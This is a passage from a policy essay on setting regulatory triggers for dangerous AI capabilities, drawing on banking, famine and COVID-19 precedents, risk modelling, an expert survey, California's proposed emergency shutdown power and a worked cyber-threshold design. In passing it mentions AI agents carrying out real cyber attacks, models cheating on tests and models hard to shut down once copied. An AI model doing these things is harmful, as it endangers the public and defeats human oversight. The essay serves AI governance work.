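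| Bank capital | Capital ratios | The bank, with checks by supervisors | Limits on growth, a recovery plan, then closure | Late; SVB was in the top category when it failed | Triggers that do not depend on capital; deadlines for solving known problems |
| Famine | Hunger, child malnutrition and deaths | Aid agencies and governments, with expert review | Nothing by law, though aid usually rises | Late; nobody could count deaths in some wars | Birthweight as an earlier sign; faster methods |
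| COVID-19 in Germany | Recorded infections | Local health offices | Curfew and closures | Late; testing and vaccination changed the figure's meaning | Parliament switched to hospital admissions |
| Training compute | Operations used in training | The developer | Safety duties in the EU, unless the developer wins an exception | Catches ageing models and can miss strong ones | Regular reviews; a second cutoff |
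| Biological and cyber abilities | Test scores and expert findings | Mostly the developer | Nothing until company leaders decide | Unclear evidence; companies rewrote their rules | Precautionary activation |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Pace of progress or share of work automated | The developer; METR once, at Anthropic | Little | A sustained speed-up is visible only afterwards | Waiting periods between models |

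### Where the cases differ

Late triggers are the most common failure in the table. False alarms appear less often, partly because they are harder to count. The EU's compute cutoff is the clearest exception.

The processes also grow at very different speeds, so they should be compared by how much each one grows before a response works. In the German example, infections doubled every ten days and hospital admissions peaked 18 days after the first high reading, which is 1.8 doublings. AI task length doubles about every four months, so it would double about three times during the twelve-month delay in the earlier examples. By this measure, AI leaves less room for a late start than the epidemic did. SVB left almost none, since its depositors tried to withdraw most of their money within two days.

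We can at least work out the danger point for banks and hospitals. For a bank it is insolvency, and for a region's hospitals it is a known number of intensive-care patients. Both triggers still went wrong because the proxy gradually stopped tracking the danger. Inflation has no clear break at either of the usual cutoffs, and for AI nobody knows where the danger point is.

Banks and AI developers produce the figures that determine their own obligations, so both could game them. Having a government measure instead does not always help. Argentina's government falsified its price index, and governments sometimes lead famine analyses in which they have a stake.

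Infections and prices can also stop rising, so officials can lift restrictions. A trained AI model does not lose its abilities, and better software around it may add to them. Once other people have copies of the model, its developer cannot recall them. Officials can therefore reverse their response to most false alarms about AI, with some losses, but they may be unable to make up for a late trigger.

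### Starting from an acceptable risk

One way to choose a threshold is to decide how much risk is acceptable and work backwards. In the method Koessler and colleagues describe, somebody first sets a limit on the probability of a given harm. Analysts then map the ways a model could lead to that harm and look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. The same analysis identifies safeguards that would bring the risk back below the limit. US nuclear regulators already use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate.

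Lawmakers based the EU's compute cutoff of 10²⁵ floating-point operations on the size of the leading models in 2023, so officials cannot tell from the number whether it should now rise or fall. If lawmakers had derived it from a stated risk, officials could check each assumption as models changed.

British nuclear regulators set two limits on the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public. They treat a risk above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A power station's risk can stay between those limits for decades, but a risk that doubled every four months would rise from the lower limit to the upper one in about 27 months. For AI, the lower limit would be the useful trigger, because it leaves time to act before the risk becomes unacceptable.

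Setting the limit involves value judgements that no test can settle: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make these judgements. They also advise against basing any decision on a risk estimate alone, which is sensible because banks could easily influence their own capital ratios.

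The industry's view is similar. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, which several large AI developers founded, treats capability thresholds as a compromise between compute and risk thresholds. It also describes outcome-based thresholds, which Meta uses. Meta starts with an outcome it wants to prevent, such as an automated break-in to a well-defended company network, and tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" an attack that leads to it. The weakness is the word "uniquely", because if two companies have equally dangerous models, neither model is unique and both might stay below their thresholds.

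Some companies' cyber thresholds are more specific than those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the published ones. One of Meta's scenarios involves software flaws that a team of human experts would need at least a month to find. Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, would act if its model cut the cost of finding new flaws at least tenfold. Testers can measure a month of work or a tenfold cut in cost more easily than "meaningful" help. Other companies, including Cohere and Nvidia, acknowledged cyber risks but had set no threshold.

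California's lawmakers have conceded that size is not a sufficient guide to risk. They wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the state's frontier AI law, that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future. A state-commissioned expert report that June had also recommended considering risk evaluations and how widely people use a model, as well as size, according to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms’* (Fiona Jackson, 2025).

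### Quick tests and limit tests

A threshold described in words still needs a test to show whether a model has crossed it. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed pairing each capability threshold, which he called a "tripwire", with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in principle. For a biological weapon, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Limit evals are slow and expensive, so companies would normally use cheaper tests, designed so that a model that failed them would almost certainly fail the limit eval too.

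He also gave criteria for choosing tripwires. A tripwire should describe an ability that could plausibly cause harm and might emerge fairly soon. The ability should need safeguards that are hard to provide, since otherwise no advance commitment is necessary. The potential damage should be large, with either a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. If "nontrivial" means 1 per cent and "substantial" means 10 per cent, both conditions give an expected loss of about $1 billion. The description should also be clear enough to guide the design of a limit test.

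His six candidates cover chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, persuasion and automated AI research. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework four months later, so people who accept the general method can still disagree about which dangers to include.

Quick tests are reassuring only while models fail them, and Anthropic's models already pass most of the company's quick biological tests. A limit test measures something closer to the harm, but its result often comes too late, as with the laboratory trial with novices or the death rate in a famine. Limit tests are more practical for cyber attacks, because experts can test a model on real software, as they did with Astra.

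Safeguards should therefore begin when a model passes the quick tests, and a limit test should then determine whether they continue. The drawback is that some safeguards will apply for months to models that later fail the limit test.

### Calculating the risk

Koessler and colleagues' method requires estimating the probability of harm from a model's abilities. Jackson and colleagues suggest doing this with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of the events that lead to a harm, with a probability for each event given the ones before it. New evidence about one event changes the estimates for the others.

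Suppose analysts think there is a 30 per cent chance that a model can find serious software flaws. If it can, an attacker who uses it will find a usable flaw half the time, and otherwise only 2 per cent of the time. One usable flaw in five leads to a successful attack. The chance of success is then

(0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02) × 0.2 = 3.3 per cent

The model then passes a test that 80 per cent of models with the ability pass, and 10 per cent of models without it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it has the ability rises to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.07), or 77 per cent, and the chance of a successful attack rises to 7.8 per cent. If the limit is 5 per cent, the model has crossed it. But if one usable flaw in ten leads to a successful attack, instead of one in five, the chance is 3.9 per cent, which is below the limit. The calculation makes the disagreement explicit, but whether the model crosses the limit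 still depends on a guess about how often a usable flaw leads to a successful attack.

GAO's model of bank failure shows that risk estimates can be useful when there are hundreds of past failures to base them on, but there is no comparable record of AI disasters.

When the nuclear industry adopted these methods, it had little experience of serious accidents either. Its 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* divided an accident into component failures and combined their probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this works when engineers can list the ways a system can fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI model. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and finds no agreement on the best method, although the EU's code of practice requires developers to use the "state of the art". It also warns that experts find it hard to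 give well-calibrated probabilities and that large networks are hard to compute. For now, a risk calculation is more useful for finding the assumptions that matter most than as the sole trigger for action.

### What 166 experts agreed on

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey on these questions. Researchers at Oxford, the policy institute GovAI and the OECD invited 379 experts in the autumn of 2024, of whom 268 belonged to an OECD network on AI policy and 111 were other AI researchers. The 166 who took part were asked to rate 98 statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. About 160 answered the first question and about 113 the last. The researchers also held a public consultation to gather views the survey might have missed.

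Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that different kinds of threshold should serve different purposes. They wanted thresholds to be justified, verifiable by outsiders and enforceable by governments, to allow for uncertainty, and to stay useful as AI changes. The questionnaire also included a question on whether thresholds should be quantitative, but the researchers do not list this among the qualities participants generally agreed on.

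The experts worried about conflicts of interest and expected that companies might underestimate risks to stay below a limit. They disagreed about how many levels there should be and what role training compute should play, but widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

Most thought a company should disclose publicly that it had crossed a threshold, but they disagreed on what it should do next. The bank watch lists, which did not oblige anyone to act, suggest this gap is serious. Disclosure could put pressure on a company, as a famine declaration does on donors, but the company would still have to decide what to do.

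The survey is weak evidence on whether thresholds are a good idea. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked this directly and that their questions may have suggested that thresholds are desirable. The survey also took place before any company had activated safeguards as a precaution.

### California's test of compelling evidence

A report to California's governor in November 2026 proposes a shutdown power that doesn't depend on a numerical threshold. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials could order a developer to stop a model if there is "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, although the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and withdraw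 the order once the immediate danger passed. The state's emergency agency would investigate after each order.

The power is meant for when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists further proposals from the governor's office, including state safety standards, independent testing throughout development, and a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. The legislature has not adopted any of them yet.

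A general standard of evidence covers dangers that nobody foresaw, and problems that capability thresholds miss, such as the behaviour of GPT-6.1 Astra. Because it sets no numerical limit, companies also cannot arrange their figures to stay just below one. Numerical limits can leave gaps. California's existing law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk partly as one involving at least 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of stronger rules want a lower threshold for reporting incidents that would cover events like the summer's attacks by AI agents.

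The main drawback of a high standard is delay. Suppose a week's shutdown costs $200 million and would avert $10 billion of damage. The cost-loss rule favours a shutdown once the probability of the damage exceeds 2 per cent. If a court reads "compelling" as "more likely than not", officials would have to wait until the probability exceeds 50 per cent. A high standard protects companies from a nervous or politically motivated official, and a wrongful shutdown could harm many users. But the standard would also leave California's officials as much room to wait as SVB's supervisors had.

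Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for risk managers, asks whether anyone knows which evidence would justify an order, who has the authority to give it, and whether the shutdown procedure works. California's report partly addresses the last question. It would require companies to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers and have independent bodies test them regularly, according to the Arabic-language newspaper Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The report also acknowledges that models already running on independent servers elsewhere are difficult to disable.

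How close a trigger can be to the danger point depends on how long the response takes. If a developer can switch off a model within hours, the trigger can be close, and officials can wait for good evidence. Protecting a model from theft or repairing the systems it could attack takes months, so those measures have to start before the danger is imminent. California's shutdown power would therefore work best as a last resort, after earlier triggers have started the slower measures.

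The report also proposes shortening the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The 13 days saved could be decisive during an attack, but an ability that doubles every four months would complete only about a tenth of a doubling in that time.

### A worked design: setting the number

Suppose a government fears that an AI agent could break into the control systems of electricity companies without human help. The figures in this design are invented. The government tests a model on practice break-ins, rates each by the hours an expert would need, and records the longest one the model completes in at least one of ten attempts. One success is enough because a real attacker can try repeatedly.

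As Koessler and colleagues suggest, the government starts with an acceptable risk, in this case at most a 1 per cent chance each year of an attack that does $10 billion of damage. Analysts expect 40 serious attempts a year, so each can have at most about a 1 in 4,000 chance of success. Experts then judge how capable a model must be, measured in hours of expert work, to exceed that chance. They give 160 hours a probability of 20 per cent, 320 hours 60 per cent and 640 hours 20 per cent. The government takes 160 hours, about a month of work, as the danger point.

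If the ability doubles every four months, planning for 160 hours instead of 320 starts the safeguards four months earlier. At $5 million a month, this costs an extra $20 million, but it removes a 20 per cent chance of being late. If being late adds one percentage point to the probability of a $10 billion attack, it costs $100 million on average. Removing the 20 per cent chance is therefore worth $20 million, which just covers the extra expense. If the safeguards cost more than $5 million a month, the government should plan for 320 hours.

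Protecting the electricity companies takes six months. The government tests models every six weeks, and each test takes two weeks. The total delay can therefore reach eight months, or two doublings, so the formula puts the trigger level at a quarter of the danger point, or 40 hours. Halving this in case the tests show only half the true level gives 20 hours. In the worst case, the dates would be:

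| Month | Event | Test reading | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The rule takes effect | 5 hours | 10 hours |
| 8 | The model crosses the trigger level just after a test | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| 9.5 | The next test begins | 26 hours | 52 hours |
| 10 | The result arrives and the response begins | 28 hours | 57 hours |
| 16 | The protection is complete | 80 hours | 160 hours |

Germany's emergency brake supports leaving a margin this large, because restrictions took time to affect hospitals. If the tests prove accurate, though, the protection will be ready four months early and will cost another $20 million.

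The test interval is short because banks often failed too quickly for quarterly accounts to give warning. If the government tested only every six months, the trigger level would have to fall to about 9 hours. Testing every six weeks means about nine rounds a year, which would cost about $4.5 million at $500,000 each. Frequent deadlines can also lead to rushed work, as Anthropic found, so the regular rounds should use the quick tests, with limit tests only when there is a specific reason.

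### A worked design: evidence and consequences

The number should not be the only trigger. The government should also act if a model finds an unknown flaw in well-protected software and turns it into a working attack, or if investigators confirm that a model did most of the work in a real attack. Jackson and colleagues' first paper describes two such attacks in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited skills used an AI agent against 17 organisations in a month. In the other, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

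Any one of the three signs is enough to trigger action, whereas a famine classification requires all three of its tests to be met. If each sign detects 70 per cent of dangerous models and the signs are independent, 97 per cent of those models will be detected by at least one sign and only 34 per cent by all three. But if each sign has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one false alarm a year is about 14 per cent. In practice the signs will not be fully independent, so the gain in detection will be smaller.

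The rule also has to cover inconclusive tests. Before testing, the outside tester decides how to score cheating and failed attempts. If reasonable readings of the result fall on both sides of 20 hours, as they would have for GPT-5.6 Sol, the safeguards begin at once and the developer has 30 days to show that the model is below the trigger level. Anthropic and OpenAI already accepted this burden of proof when they activated safeguards as a precaution. Without it, unclear evidence can become a reason not to act, as happened in the disputes over IAS 29 in Ghana and Malawi. The drawback is that some harmless models will face restrictions because a test was poor. The burden should shift to the developer only when results conflict, because the trigger level already allows for tests that underestimate a model's abilities.

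A calendar date guards against the quick tests missing the ability altogether. At the expected rate, a reading of 5 hours will reach 20 in eight months, so the date is set for then. If nothing has set off the trigger by that date, the tester runs harder and more careful exercises that would take experts 40 hours, and the safeguards begin unless the model fails those exercises. The Signature Bank case supports setting such a date, since supervisors left problems from 2018 unresolved until the bank failed in 2023. If progress has slowed, the date leads to one unnecessary round of tests. If the ability has started to double every two months, it will cross the trigger level four months before the date, so the regular tests are still needed.

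In this design an outside organisation does the testing, because French employers under-reported their staff and AI developers have more control over their tests than those employers had over their payrolls. But a tester that depends on the developer for work is not fully independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reports. A public body therefore assigns the testers, an option California's report also raises, and a levy on developers pays for them. Given Argentina's experience, the government should not be able to change the results before publication. Outside testing gives more people access to valuable secrets and adds delay. If a test took 85 days, as METR's investigation of Anthropic did, the trigger level would have to fall to about 14 hours.

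When the trigger fires, the consequences follow without a further decision. The developer must immediately limit advanced cyber work to approved defenders, and electricity companies get access to the model to find and repair their own weaknesses. If the tester cannot confirm after six months that the protections work, the developer must withdraw the model's cyber functions. The bank watch lists show why the first step should be compulsory. It should also be mild, because a trigger this far below the danger point will often fire unnecessarily. Even a mild step will take useful tools away from honest security researchers, as may have happened to some of Astra's users.

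The restrictions should be harder to lift than to impose. To lift them, two careful tests, three months apart, must both measure the model at below 10 hours. In Gaza, relief was repeatedly followed by renewed hunger, which supports setting the exit level below the trigger level. A model's abilities do not fade as an epidemic does, so it would normally test below 10 hours only if the original reading was wrong. If each test has an independent one-in-five chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, both will do so only 4 per cent of the time. If the alarm was false, requiring the second test prolongs the restrictions by at least three months, at a cost of $15 million. Better defences could also end the restrictions. If repairs raised the danger point fourfold, the government could raise the trigger level to 80 hours.

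Finally, the government must give six months' notice before it relaxes the rule. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it first had to meet it, and a notice period would prevent the government from relaxing the rule to suit a model already awaiting its test. Kydland and Prescott suggested two years for monetary rules, but in that time the ability in question would grow 64-fold. Even in six months it would grow 2.8-fold, so a mistaken threshold could cause considerable damage before anyone could correct it. The government can tighten the rule at once, but this makes planning harder for developers and could make the rule steadily stricter. If the rule expired after two years, as Germany's brake did after ten weeks, legislators would have to justify the trigger level again.
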